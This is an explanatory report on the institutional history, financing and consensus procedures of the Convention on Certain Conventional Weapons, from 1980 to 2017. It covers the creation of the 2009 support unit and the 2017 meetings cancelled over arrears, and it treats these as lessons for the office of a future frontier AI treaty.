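# The small institutional base of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and what a frontier AI treaty would need

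## What the Convention is and what a treaty's institutions do

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons considered to cause needless suffering to soldiers or to strike civilians indiscriminately. Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the CCW. Campaigners usually describe these as weapons that choose and attack targets without a human operator's direct involvement.

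Very few staff support those talks. The CCW has no secretariat of its own, meaning a permanent staff that prepares a treaty's meetings, keeps its records and, in some treaties, checks whether members comply. Instead, an Implementation Support Unit (the support unit) does the work from within the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) in Geneva. It has two professional posts, both temporary. The treaty members' bills for 2025 totalled about 1.4 million US dollars, according to the unit's annual report, UNODA's *Informe de la Dependencia de Apoyo a la Aplicación* (2025).

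Anyone designing a frontier AI treaty, an international agreement to limit or oversee the most capable AI systems, would have to decide what sort of office to give it. The CCW is a long-running example of a treaty with an inexpensive office.

### One convention, separate protocols

Davis and Verbruggen, in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, call the CCW an umbrella treaty. The Convention contains general provisions, and the rules on particular weapons are in protocols that states join separately. A state that has joined the Convention is called a High Contracting Party, or party for short. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. Iran, Indonesia and North Korea have not joined.

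Fewer states have joined the protocols than the Convention itself, which has 128 parties. Protocol I has 121 members, Amended Protocol II (on landmines and booby traps) has 107, and Protocol V (on explosive remnants of war) has 99. Even the 2001 amendment that extended the Convention to conflicts inside a single state has only 88 acceptances. A protocol on autonomous weapons would likewise bind only the states that chose to join it, but all parties to the Convention have a say in whether to negotiate one under it.

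They have that say because the parties decide by consensus, which means a decision passes if no party formally objects. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026), a transcript of preparatory talks that September, shows the routine. The chair reads out a proposal, asks whether the committee wishes to proceed, sees no objection and declares the matter decided. Between meetings, the parties use a written silence procedure, in which a proposal circulates by letter and passes if nobody objects.

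A state can attach conditions when it lets a decision pass without objecting. When the chair asked the committee to confirm its rules of procedure, Russia's delegate agreed on the understanding that non-governmental organisations would speak only on their specialities and would not accuse any party of anything. The delegate added that the confirmation would be "null and void" if the organisations ignored this. The chair took note of the remarks and declared the rules confirmed.

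Consensus also affects what a text contains. The body that discusses autonomous weapons met formally for 30 days under its latest mandate, from 2024 to 2026, and adopted its report without objection on 4 September 2026. Days later, in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Ireland's delegate regretted the loss of language on predictability, reliability and traceability.

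The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who had chaired the work, defended the method. He argued that the CCW lets states with different security outlooks, technologies and legal traditions deal with one another directly, and that the agreed report shows this can produce results. He has a point, since a text that all the main military powers have accepted is worth having. Russia, Britain and Israel each praised the CCW as the right forum in the same session. But Russia's delegate also saw no convincing argument for new restrictions on these weapons, and a state with that view has an obvious reason to prefer a forum where it can't be outvoted. Halfway through the Review Conference of November 2026, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a news item from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots.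 The conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

### Who meets, who prepares and who pays

The CCW has five regular organs. UNODA's *Final report* (2025), from that year's Annual Meeting, gives the calendar that the parties set for 2026.

| Organ | What it does | Schedule for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
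| Annual Meeting | Brings all parties together to adopt budgets, dates and mandates | None, because the Review Conference took its place |
| Review Conference | Reviews the Convention, considers new protocols and sets the programme, in recent practice every five years | 5 days in November, after a 3-day Preparatory Committee in September |
| Conference under Amended Protocol II | Reviews that protocol and its members' reports each year | 1 day, plus 2 days of expert talks |
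| Conference under Protocol V | Does the same for Protocol V | 1 day, plus 1 day of expert talks |
| Group of Governmental Experts (expert group) | Has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017, with all parties free to attend | 10 days, in two sessions |

That comes to 23 days in the year. The expert group can recommend but cannot commit anyone. It sends its report to the Annual Meeting or the Review Conference, where the same governments decide again by the same rule. The two protocol conferences are themselves small treaty meetings. The agenda of the 2005 conference under Amended Protocol II included the conference's own cost arrangements, members' reports, and technology for protecting civilians from mines (United Nations, 2005).

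The support unit prepares nearly all of this. The parties created it in 2009, after almost three decades with no office of their own. The unit describes itself as the "substantive secretariat of the CCW" in UNODA's *Report of the Implementation Support Unit* (2023), and its list of tasks is long for two posts. It drafts agendas, advises chairs on procedure, registers delegates, runs the websites and databases, and chases unpaid bills. It also asks the regional groups of parties, which take turns nominating chairs, for their candidates. UNODA's Geneva branch handles the unit's personnel, finance and logistics. The branch probably lends staff too, since three of its officers staffed the 2025 Annual Meeting and the unit has only two posts.

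The UN Office at Geneva hosts the meetings and charges for conference services (rooms, interpretation, translation, documents and technical support). The parties pay through assessed contributions, which divide the treaty's costs among them based on the scale the UN uses for its own budget. The costs are modest. UNODA's *Estimated Costs Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2025) estimates 299,100 dollars for the five-day Review Conference, or roughly 60,000 a day, and 620,900 dollars for the support unit's staff in 2026.

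### Five functions of a treaty institution

Whether the Convention's small institutional base is enough depends on what the parties want it to do. Treaty institutions mostly perform five functions. From least to most demanding, these are convening meetings and keeping records, collecting reports, giving technical advice and updating rules, verifying compliance, and responding to violations or emergencies.

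Convening meetings and keeping records require rooms, interpreters and someone who can find the documents. The CCW does both fully, and its support unit spends most of its working year on them.

Collecting reports takes a little more, because governments forget or don't bother to submit them. Each party is due to report every year on its compliance with the Convention, and members of Amended Protocol II and Protocol V are due to report under those too. The support unit sends reminders, offers training, keeps the databases and publishes a report if the government allows it. By mid-September 2023 it had received compliance reports from 55 parties, or 43 percent. The rates under Amended Protocol II and Protocol V were 49 and 47 percent. So the CCW does collect reports, but fewer than half of those due. UNODA's list of the unit's duties doesn't include checking whether reports are accurate.

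To get technical advice and keep its rules up to date, a treaty needs people who follow the technology and a procedure for changing obligations in response to what they learn. The CCW has a partial version of both. It has no standing scientific staff, but governments bring their own legal, military and technical specialists to the expert group, and the support unit can help a little. In 2023, at the chair's request, the unit compiled the definitions of autonomous weapons that parties had offered over the years. Changing the rules takes a new protocol or an amendment, and either requires consensus. The parties have reached consensus before, on two further protocols and the 2001 amendment. On autonomous weapons, they agreed a working characterisation in September 2026, twelve years after the talks began. Norway's delegate welcomed the result but told the Preparatory Committee that several important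 measures had not matured in time to go into the text.

Verification means checking whether a government is keeping its promises, using sources other than its own word. It requires inspectors or monitoring equipment, analysts who can interpret the results, and a right of access that governments have agreed to in advance. The CCW has none of these. The Biological Weapons Convention, which also relies on a small support unit in Geneva, lacks them too, and its members have spent years discussing verification. CBW Events, which reports on those meetings, records a working-group session with separate days for scientific developments, transparency, and compliance and verification.

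Responding to violations or emergencies is the most demanding function, because somebody has to be on call with the authority to act quickly. The CCW's bodies meet for only a few weeks a year, and an accused party can block any decision about its own conduct. The parties can use the silence procedure between meetings, but it is slow. In June 2026 they took a week to endorse an uncontested nominee for president of the Review Conference. A dangerous incident would need a faster response and would be far more contentious.

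The CCW therefore performs the two least demanding functions and part of the third, but not verification or response. A larger budget could pay for interpreters, databases and scientific staff, but only the parties can grant a right to inspect or to act despite an objection.

### Money, UN services and consent

Even for the more modest items on the list, the CCW depends on money, UN services and the consent of every party. A meeting can fail if any one of these is missing. The failures look alike from outside, because the meeting isn't held and its agenda is postponed, but they need very different remedies.

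The Convention's meetings depend on parties paying on time. A party that has not paid its assessed contribution by the due date is in arrears. Davis and Verbruggen explain that the UN wants all the money for a meeting before it starts, so even small arrears from a few parties can force the cancellation of a session that most governments have already paid for. The expert group lost its first session in 2017 this way. The parties had scheduled it on condition that the finances were in order by 1 March, a condition reprinted in that year's final report (United Nations, 2017). Since 2019, the Working Capital Fund, a reserve of voluntary payments, has helped keep the support unit running while contributions come in.

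The CCW would depend on UN services even if every party paid on time. Its support unit works under UN staff and finance rules, the UN issues the invoices, and the UN Office at Geneva provides the interpreters and meeting rooms. The UN Secretary-General is also the treaty's depositary, the official who holds the text and the record of who has joined. Two posts are enough only because the UN provides so much else. A free-standing treaty body would have to hire or buy all of this, so the CCW's budget is a poor guide to what that would cost. The arrangement also exposes the CCW to UN problems unrelated to weapons. If the UN cut interpretation hours or froze hiring in Geneva, all parties would be affected, including those that pay on time.

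Before a meeting can discuss substance, the parties must agree by consensus on a chair, an agenda and rules of procedure. In 2025 the parties had paid 91.4 percent of the year's bill by the end of August, but the Annual Meeting still shrank from three days to one because the only nomination for a chair came with that condition. A year later, a dispute over the rights of observers disrupted the opening of the Review Conference, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). More money would probably not have helped in either case.

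The Biological Weapons Convention has run into the same obstacle. CBW Events (2025) traces the treaty's lack of substantive annual meetings to Russian objections over how observers might take part. The objections kept the parties from adopting the rules of procedure they needed to hold such meetings. Business that those meetings should have handled, including the budget and the annual report of the treaty's own support unit, had not been properly discussed since the last Review Conference.

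## 1980 to 2009: a treaty with no office of its own

The governments that adopted the Convention in Geneva on 10 October 1980 gave nearly all of its administration to the UN Secretary-General, who "shall be the Depositary" under Article 10 of the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980). The Secretary-General has to tell all states who has signed or joined, which protocols they have accepted, when each text takes effect and who has withdrawn. This registry work requires no knowledge of mines or incendiary weapons.

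The treaty provides for conferences only on request. A party that wants an amendment or a new protocol sends its proposal to the Secretary-General, who notifies the other parties and asks whether they want a conference on it. If a majority of at least eighteen parties agrees, the Secretary-General "shall promptly convene" one. Eighteen was a high threshold in the early years, because the Convention took effect in December 1983, only six months after the twentieth state had joined. Apart from a clause on reviews, the text provides for no other meetings.

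It also has no secretariat, no standing committee and no article on money. It leaves open who pays for a conference, who drafts the papers and what rules of procedure apply. The text does not mention consensus either, which Canada's delegate told the 2009 Annual Meeting was a practice "voluntarily adopted by the Parties", according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 1st meeting* (2010).

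The negotiators considered creating one body, a consultative committee of experts that could verify the facts when someone alleged a violation. West Germany proposed it and France co-sponsored it, but the conference could not agree on it. Several governments recorded their disappointment in declarations, which are printed in the UN treaty register's entry for the *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*. Italy wanted the parties to take up the committee again at the earliest opportunity. China, signing in 1981, complained that the lack of supervision or verification weakened the treaty's binding force. France reserved the right to bring proposals to the first conference under Article 8.

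So the lack of a verification body was deliberate. The lack of an office is harder to interpret, because these declarations concern verification and do not mention a secretariat. A committee that meets when someone makes an accusation would have needed some staff, but its role differs from that of a staff that books rooms and keeps files.

### Two protocols with their own conferences

Regular meetings came with the later protocols. Amended Protocol II, adopted in 1996, has an article headed "Consultations of High Contracting Parties", according to the contents list of *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a booklet from GICHD, a demining centre in Geneva. The United Nations' *Final document* (2009) came out of the eleventh annual conference of the protocol's members, held on 11 November 2009.

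Amended Protocol II also has a rule on funding, which the 1980 text lacks. Members and any non-member states that take part pay for the conference "in accordance with the United Nations scale of assessment adjusted appropriately", according to a United Nations cost note. The scale needs adjusting because fewer states share the cost.

Protocol V followed in 2003 and took effect in November 2006. Its cost rule is much the same, according to the text published by IHRDA, an African human rights institute. Its members hold a conference when a majority of them, again at least eighteen, agree to one. The conference reviews how the protocol is working, considers how members carry it out at home (including their annual reports), and prepares for Review Conferences.

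Both protocols therefore settled who would pay for a meeting, but their cost clauses don't cover a permanent staff to prepare it. Each protocol also required its own paperwork. A single meeting of Protocol V experts had a separate three-page budget, the United Nations' *Estimated costs of the Meeting of Experts of the High Contracting Parties* (2007). According to a United Nations summary record, the agenda of that protocol's 2009 conference included electing a president, appointing a secretary-general and adopting arrangements for the conference's costs.

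By then the parties to the Convention itself were also meeting every year. In November 2009 the three meetings filled a working week. The Protocol V conference took two days and ended on 10 November, according to UN Geneva's *States Forge Further Efforts at Strengthening Implementation of Protocol on Explosive Remnants* (2009). The Amended Protocol II conference followed on Wednesday, and the Convention's Annual Meeting took Thursday and Friday. Many of the same states took part, but the three bodies were legally separate. A letter sent to all parties in October 2008 referred to six legal regimes, made up of the Convention and its five protocols.

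The parties had also created work that continued between meetings. At the 2006 Review Conference, they agreed to report every year on their compliance, to set up a pool of experts, and to follow a plan for recruiting new members. A sponsorship programme paid for delegates, mostly from least-developed and mine-affected countries, to attend meetings. Someone had to maintain the database of reports, the roster of experts and the list of sponsored delegates.

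The parties then negotiated on cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many smaller explosives over an area. An earlier expert group met on the subject five times in 2008 and twice in 2009, with an extra informal week that August, according to a press summary by UN Geneva (2009). The delegate of Laos said there had been twelve weeks of meetings since the start of 2008. For 2010 the parties scheduled seven meetings over 20 days, half of them on cluster munitions. The 20 days are close to the 23 they set for 2026.

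### Who did the work before 2009

The Geneva Branch of the UN disarmament office did the secretariat work. In November 2008 its director, a Mr Caughley, told the parties that two political affairs officers worked on the Convention, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 3rd meeting* (2010). He said the parties paid for one, while the UN's regular budget paid for the other, Peter Kolarov, and for a documentation officer.

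All UN members contribute to the regular budget, so states outside the CCW were paying for part of its administration, though probably without noticing amounts this small. Kolarov also served as secretary-general of the Annual Meetings of 2008 and 2009. In 2009 the UN Secretary-General nominated Kolarov and the parties confirmed the choice, so the treaty's most senior official was a UN employee whom the parties neither recruited nor paid.

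Delegates praised this staff but worried that it was too small. Australia's delegate called the support excellent but already overstretched. Canada's delegate said the support budget had not grown in proportion to the number of protocols or the volume of work, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 2nd meeting* (2011), which covers the afternoon of 12 November 2009. That year's chair, Ambassador Babacar Carlos Mbaye of Senegal, went further, telling the parties it was "virtually impossible" to manage so many parallel activities with the resources available. Mbaye had written the draft decision to create a unit, so he had a reason to stress the problem, but the calendar supports his claim.

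### The proposal stalls over cost

In 2008, the presiding officers of the Annual Meeting and the two protocol conferences jointly proposed to all parties a dedicated unit of three full-time professionals inside the Geneva Branch. They expected it to provide continuity, preserve institutional memory and make the secretariat's work more professional, at a cost that would be minimal compared with the gains.

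Most speakers at the 2008 meeting liked the idea, but several wanted to know the cost first. Japan asked how much the unit would cost and how the parties would share the bill. Mexico wanted cost projections for the short, medium and long term, and the grades of the three staff. Colombia and the United States also wanted financial details, and the United States accepted that the unit was needed but would not back it without them. The Dutch delegate lost patience with Japan and said it was contradictory to stress the Convention's importance while staying non-committal about paying for it.

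Kolarov estimated that two professional posts would cost about 400,000 dollars, or about a fifth of the estimated 2008 budget of 2 million dollars. The letter had proposed three posts, but the third was probably Kolarov's own, which the UN already funded. The Biological Weapons Convention's unit, which Cuba's delegate recommended as a model, cost about 500,000 dollars a year for three officers.

Caughley told the meeting that the issue was "not a question of organization but rather a problem of resources". The parties postponed the decision for a year.

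### The debate of November 2009

On 26 October 2009, Mbaye circulated a two-page draft decision, *Establishment of an implementation support unit* (United Nations, 2009). It had broad support when the parties discussed it on 12 November. Sweden, speaking for the European Union, backed it, as did Brazil, China, Turkey, Morocco, Belarus, Bangladesh, Laos and Guatemala. Switzerland's delegate argued that the Convention "needed its own secretariat", the most ambitious description anyone gave. Canada, which had spoken in favour in 2008 but admitted to some initial reservations about money, also supported the draft.

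Russia also supported the draft, on the condition that the parties avoid excessive bureaucracy and stay within established levels of spending under the CCW. Taken literally, this meant the parties could create the office only by finding the money elsewhere in the treaty's budget.

Japan remained the most persistent questioner. Its delegate thought existing mechanisms already performed the tasks in the draft, and asked what new tasks could require three full-time staff. Japan also wanted job descriptions for the current and proposed staff. Its question about new tasks was fair, because the Geneva Branch already drafted agendas, circulated documents and maintained databases. The case for the unit was mainly that dedicated CCW staff would do this work more reliably, a benefit that is difficult to put in a cost estimate.

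Mexico wanted a proper assessment of what parties needed before anyone created a unit, and preferred to leave the decision to the 2011 Review Conference. India also thought this was a matter for a Review Conference but did not oppose the unit. It wanted the conference to examine "the functioning and the continuation" of the unit. Israel agreed that the conference should look at the unit's role again, and asked for a very precise mandate.

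India's other concern was who should pay. In both years its delegates argued that the Geneva Branch should get more money from the UN's regular budget, in 2008 because the Convention was a UN instrument. On this view, the UN was partly responsible for administering the Convention, and a unit that the parties paid for themselves might relieve it of that responsibility. India proposed that the decision include wording already agreed in 2008, that the growing workload "could benefit from a strengthened UNODA, Geneva branch".

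Only Norway rejected the proposed unit outright, saying there was no need for a new support mechanism "for the time being". Its delegate said little about the unit's price. Oslo had hosted the signing of a separate treaty banning cluster munitions, the Convention on Cluster Munitions, in December 2008, and Norway saw no sense in negotiating a weaker text on the same weapons under the CCW. It questioned the time and resources already spent and wanted the expert group's meetings to stop, so it probably saw little reason to add staff to service them.

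### What the parties decided

The parties created the Implementation Support Unit at the same two-day meeting, in paragraphs 34 to 37 of its final report. The report also included India's phrase about a stronger Geneva Branch, but as an observation that committed nobody to spending anything. The parties could not have ordered the funding anyway, because the UN General Assembly sets the regular budget.

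UNODA's *CCW Implementation Support Unit* gives the tasks in shortened form. The unit:

- provides administrative support and documents for the meetings under the Convention, Amended Protocol II and Protocol V
- helps parties communicate with one another and, on request, with international organisations
- acts as the contact point for information that parties send or receive
- helps parties carry out the Convention, if they ask
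- promotes wider membership
- performs any other duty that the parties give it.

Paragraph 36 also makes the unit responsible for developing and maintaining the CCW's website and databases as the Annual Meetings instruct, according to the unit's annual report, *Rapport de l’Unité d’appui à l’application* (United Nations, 2025). The head of the unit reports to the Annual Meeting. During the debate, Australia's delegate had suggested a similar arrangement, in which the unit would be directly accountable to the parties.

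The parties placed the unit inside the Geneva Branch, as the officers had proposed, and pay for it through their yearly contributions. It has two posts today, one fewer than in the 2008 proposal.

The list includes nothing like the committee West Germany wanted in 1980, and it does not let the unit call a meeting. The parties gave the unit no source of income separate from their annual bills, and it had no reserve until they set up the Working Capital Fund ten years later.

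A small unit may still have been worth having. In 2009, 28 of the 110 parties, about a quarter, submitted compliance reports. Slovakia's delegate thought some governments didn't know about their reporting duties or the guides to them. By 2023 the rate had reached 43 percent. Not all of the increase can be attributed to the unit, because the reporting scheme was only three years old in 2009 and would probably have become more familiar anyway.

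### Choice or omission?

Governments may have kept the CCW's institutional base small on purpose, because they wanted a cheap treaty under their own control. They rejected a verification committee in 1980, then adopted two protocols with conferences and cost clauses but no dedicated staff. In 2008 they put off a decision on a unit that would have cost little by the standards of any foreign ministry. When they finally acted, Russia wanted no extra spending and Israel wanted tight terms of reference.

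The other reading is that nobody planned it. The 1980 text suits a treaty whose members expect to meet rarely and can borrow a few UN officials when they need them. The parties then added a conference in one decade and another in the next, along with reporting schemes and weeks of negotiations. No single addition was large enough to force a discussion about staff. By the time the presiding officers raised the matter, three people were supporting a programme that the 1980 text had not provided for.

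The records suggest that the treaty had no office before 2008 because governments had overlooked the matter. In the debates of 2008 and 2009, nobody defended the lack of an office as a virtue, though someone probably would have if governments had been protecting it for three decades. The decision itself was deliberate, since the parties by then had a proposal and a price in front of them. There is better evidence that they wanted to save money than that they wanted control. Delegates asked about money far more often than about the unit's powers, and requests for a clear mandate and a line of accountability are normal for any new office.

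No delegate in these debates asked for more than three professionals, so it would also be wrong to blame the result on a few reluctant states using the consensus rule against a majority with bigger plans. Turkey's delegate, who supported the unit and had offered money for it the year before, called it "relatively modest". Switzerland talked of a secretariat but backed the same draft.

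## 2010 to 2017: unpaid contributions and cancelled meetings

For several years the new support unit kept operating even though some parties did not pay their share. The UN Office at Geneva organised meetings on the expectation that late money would arrive. *Diplomatic Efforts to Address Killer Robots Falter*, a 2017 press release from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (now Stop Killer Robots), reports that Brazil, one of the larger contributors, had last paid its CCW share in 2010. The parties continued to meet, and between 2014 and 2016 they also held three informal meetings on autonomous weapons.

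In 2016 the UN stopped advancing the money. The next year the parties lost eight of the eighteen meeting days they had planned, including what would have been the first formal session on autonomous weapons.

### Paying for a meeting

The UN's regular budget contributes nothing to the CCW, according to UNODA's *Financial Matters*. The states that take part in a meeting cover its full cost, in six steps:

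1. The secretariat estimates the cost. The estimate covers conference services and the support unit's own work, according to UNODA's final report on the November 2017 Annual Meeting.
2. The parties adopt the estimate by consensus, normally late in the year before. The secretariat still sends them a costing note to help them decide, as the United Nations did for the expert group's 2026 sessions.
3. The UN divides the total among the parties, using the adjusted UN scale.
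4. The UN sends each government an invoice, which includes any unpaid amounts from earlier years.
5. Governments pay the UN.
6. The UN releases the money, and only then can staff in Geneva book interpreters, order translations or renew contracts.

The fifth step is the weak one because the 1980 treaty sets no penalty for a government that doesn't pay. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can take away the vote of a member that falls behind on its payments, but the CCW can't do the same because it decides by consensus.

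Meetings under Amended Protocol II and Protocol V follow the same steps, but a different set of states pays for them. A state that belongs to the Convention and both protocols contributes to all three sets of meetings. States that attend without having joined also owe a share, which the UN calculates after the meeting, once it knows who attended.

### The formula and an example

The UN scale gives each UN member a percentage of the organisation's regular budget, based mainly on national income. Those percentages add up to 100 for the UN as a whole. They add up to less for the CCW, because some UN members have not joined it, so the UN scales them up until they cover the whole cost:

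contribution = total cost × (the state's UN rate ÷ the sum of the UN rates of all states charged)

If the result is below 100 dollars, the state pays 100 dollars. The parties wrote that minimum into their rules in November 2017 to help cover the cost of issuing and collecting small bills.

*Projection of NWB financial contributions based on the BTWC* (Zanders, 2017) lists a UN rate of 3.823 percent for Brazil and 0.006 percent for Afghanistan, which joined the CCW in 2017. If a meeting cost 300,000 dollars, about the estimate for the 2026 Review Conference, and the rates of the states charged added up to 97 percent, Brazil would owe about 11,800 dollars and Afghanistan about 19 dollars.

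Brazil's share is then 300,000 × 3.823 ÷ 97, or about 11,824 dollars. Afghanistan's is 300,000 × 0.006 ÷ 97, or 18.56 dollars, so it owes the minimum of 100 dollars instead.

If Brazil doesn't pay, the meeting is short by 11,824 dollars, or 3.9 percent of its cost. It would take 118 states paying the minimum to bring in that much, and the CCW had only 124 parties in May 2017. The formula doesn't require other parties to cover the shortfall when a party stays in the treaty without paying. If Brazil left, its rate would drop out of the sum, everyone else's bill would rise by about 4 percent, and the meeting would be fully funded.

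A gap of 4 percent would probably be manageable in a single year, but Brazil's contributions were unpaid for six years, from 2011 to 2016. If costs and rates had stayed constant at the levels in the example, those years would have added up to nearly a quarter of one year's bill.

### Why debts began to stop meetings

The UN treats treaty meetings like these as extra-budgetary, meaning that it organises them but participating states must pay the full cost, with nothing coming from the UN's regular budget. The United Nations' *Financial predictability and sustainability of UN assessed contributions* (2019) gives the clearest account of this arrangement. The president of a review conference wrote the paper for members of the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and added that all the disarmament treaties based in Geneva had similar financial problems, so the description probably fits the CCW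 too.

In practice the UN bore some of the cost because of how it closed its accounts. Meetings often cost less than estimated, and at the end of the year the UN credited the savings to states that had paid in full, while other states still owed money.

Suppose the 300,000-dollar meeting ends up costing only 270,000. Without Brazil's share, the UN has collected about 288,200 dollars, which is more than the meeting cost. But it then credits the states that paid with their part of the 30,000-dollar saving, or about 28,800. The meeting and the credits together come to about 298,800, so the UN is some 10,600 dollars short, which is Brazil's share of the real cost.

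Late payers even gained a little. The mine-ban president complained that states in arrears received a final invoice for their share of the actual cost, which was usually lower than the estimate punctual states had paid in advance. In one example, waiting would save Brazil about 1,200 dollars. Punctual states got the same saving as a credit, but only after the UN had held their money for a year or more.

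For a long time the UN tolerated this. According to the Arms Control Association's *BWC Meeting Stumbles Over Money, Politics*, UN staff used to commit spending on the assumption that states would pay later in the year. The CCW support unit pointed out in its 2016 report that the UN's rules had always required the money first. Enforcement then became stricter, which the unit attributed to new international accounting standards and a new management system called Umoja.

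Umoja is the software the UN now uses for nearly all its staffing and financial administration. *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament* (2017), an Arms Control Law blog post by Jean Pascal Zanders, who also compiled the table of rates above, describes how Umoja affected small treaties. Every expense, however minor, needs its own budget line, and if that line is short of money, no spending can go ahead. Staff can hardly ever move funds between lines, even temporarily. An office could therefore have money set aside for interpreters but be unable to pay salaries, or have salaries covered for months but be unable to hold a meeting.

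The post, which is mainly about the Biological Weapons Convention, quotes the CCW unit's report at length. The unit warned that the UN would no longer convene a meeting or renew a staff contract "unless the necessary cash has been received in advance and previous arrears" had been settled in full. Read literally, the condition on arrears would have let a single debtor block all of the treaty's meetings and staff contract renewals.

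The UN does not seem to have applied it so strictly. In December 2017 its finance staff told members of the Biological Weapons Convention that they still owed about 150,000 dollars in contributions going back to 2001. Work had continued all year anyway because other states had overpaid or paid early, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project. Apparently the work depended on the cash in the account, and old debts mattered because they reduced it.

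A reserve would have solved much of this, since the sums were small and most of the money did arrive eventually, but the CCW did not yet have one. Zanders notes that the Biological Weapons Convention's unit could not borrow from central UN funds either, although UNODA houses it. Both support units were treated as part of the UN for accounting, but they had to manage cash shortages without its money.

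### A Review Conference in doubt

The first meeting at risk was also the largest, the Fifth Review Conference, which was due to open on 12 December 2016. A few weeks beforehand, its organizers did not know whether it could take place. Its incoming president, Ambassador Tehmina Janjua of Pakistan, held two briefings on the finances in November. UN offices sent reminders to states with unpaid bills. Kim Won-soo, then the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, also wrote to them and raised the matter in the General Assembly's First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament.

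Much of this work fell to the support unit, whose salaries came from the contributions it was collecting. It contacted governments directly, updated the payment figures on the website and passed on messages from Janjua. The unit reported that payments had "ended up being a major area of work".

The conference took place on schedule and lasted the full five days. The following year, a speaker in the First Committee thanked the unit and UNODA's acting Geneva director for helping "immensely in overcoming the financial hurdles", according to a UN record of the debate.

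On the opening day, the head of the UN Office at Geneva's finance service and the governments of Britain, the Netherlands and Russia spoke about finance, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Fifth CCW Review Conference* (2016). Dozens of delegations spoke in the general debate that day.

By the end of the week the parties had agreed to give autonomous weapons more time and a formal status. The new expert group, chaired by Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India, would meet for ten days in 2017, in two sessions. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) scheduled the first session for April only if the parties met all financial and budgetary conditions by 1 March, and otherwise for August. The experts' meetings of Amended Protocol II and Protocol V also had fallback dates in August, and the whole calendar was "subject to available resources".

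The parties also acknowledged that funds had to be available 90 days before any meeting. They made finances a standing item on the agenda of the Annual Meeting. They also asked Ambassador Matthew Rowland of the United Kingdom, whom they elected to chair the 2017 Annual Meeting, to prepare a report on how to work within Umoja.

The April dates were close to impossible to meet from the start. Ninety days before 24 April is 24 January, less than six weeks after the conference closed, with the end-of-year holidays in between. The 1 March deadline was more lenient than the rule the parties had just acknowledged, but still tight. The UN sent out the Biological Weapons Convention's invoices for 2017 on 13 February, according to UNODA's *News from 2017* (2017). If the CCW's invoices went out around the same time, governments had about two weeks to pay, and even one that meant to pay on time could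 have missed the deadline.

### The meetings of 2017

The money did not arrive in time, and the April meetings did not take place. Rowland wrote to the parties, apparently on 1 March itself, asking them to pay both their arrears and their 2017 contributions, and warning that the available funds would cover the support unit's contracts only until the end of April. For a time the CCW was weeks away from having no dedicated staff, but money for the two officers' salaries must have come from somewhere, because both were still in post in November.

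The next meeting to be cancelled was the expert group's August session. Ninety days before 21 August was 23 May, and a week later, on 30 May, Rowland announced the cancellation, citing a lack of funds. The United Nations' session timetable, *CCW* (2017), lists a two-hour meeting of the parties on financial issues in Geneva that afternoon. The announcement can't have surprised them, since Rowland had already warned several times that meetings were likely to be cancelled.

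| Meeting | Planned dates in 2017 | Fallback | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts under Amended Protocol II | 19–20 April | 28–29 August | Did not take place |
| Experts under Protocol V | 20–21 April | 29–30 August | Did not take place |
| Expert group, first session | 24–28 April | 21–25 August | Did not take place |
| Expert group, second session | 13–17 November | None | Took place |
| Conference under Protocol V | 20 November | None | Took place |
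| Conference under Amended Protocol II | 21 November | None | Took place |
| Annual Meeting | 22–24 November | None | Took place |

The parties lost only expert meetings, probably because of timing more than anyone's priorities. By November, when the decision-making meetings took place, governments had had most of the year to pay, and the cancelled sessions had cost little or nothing.

The expert group therefore began its formal work in November with five days instead of ten. According to Davis and Verbruggen, Singh Gill called it regrettable that eighteen months had passed without a formal discussion of autonomous weapons. 116 people from industry signed an open letter urging governments to renew their efforts. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published it on 21 August, the day the cancelled session was due to open.

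How the missing week affected the substance of the talks is harder to judge. In November the group heard panels on the technology, its military uses, and the law and ethics. It failed to agree on a working definition and recommended ten more days of talks in 2018. Another week might have brought the delegates closer on terminology. But Russia and the United States thought it too early for concrete results, and under the consensus rule their view would have prevailed even after ten days. The more certain loss was meeting time, since the process had only ten days a year.

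The cancelled meetings were those where specialists review members' reports under the two protocols and prepare the annual conferences. The conferences still took place in November, without that preparation.

### Who owed the money

From February 2017 the UN published a monthly summary of payments to four treaties: the CCW, the Biological Weapons Convention, the mine-ban treaty and the Convention on Cluster Munitions. According to *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament (2)*, Zanders's follow-up post on The Trench, members of the four treaties owed a total of 929,112 dollars as of 31 March. Brazil owed 652,657 dollars of that, or 70 percent.

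These totals overstate the CCW's problem because they include debts to other treaties. Brazil owed 298,459 dollars to the Biological Weapons Convention, which leaves about 354,000 dollars for the other three treaties, including the CCW. Brazil's debt to the CCW was therefore at most about a quarter of the CCW's bills for 2025.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, also citing the UN's summary, put Brazil's share of the debt at 86 percent at the end of May. Both percentages could be right, because Brazil's share would grow if its debt stayed the same while other governments paid theirs. In that case, the total debt at the end of May would have been about 759,000 dollars, and other states would have paid about 170,000 dollars in two months.

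The press release also blamed "several states" besides Brazil without naming them. According to the Arms Control Association, the next largest debtors in the Biological Weapons Convention were Venezuela, Nigeria, Libya and Argentina. The CCW has a different membership, so the order there may not have been the same.

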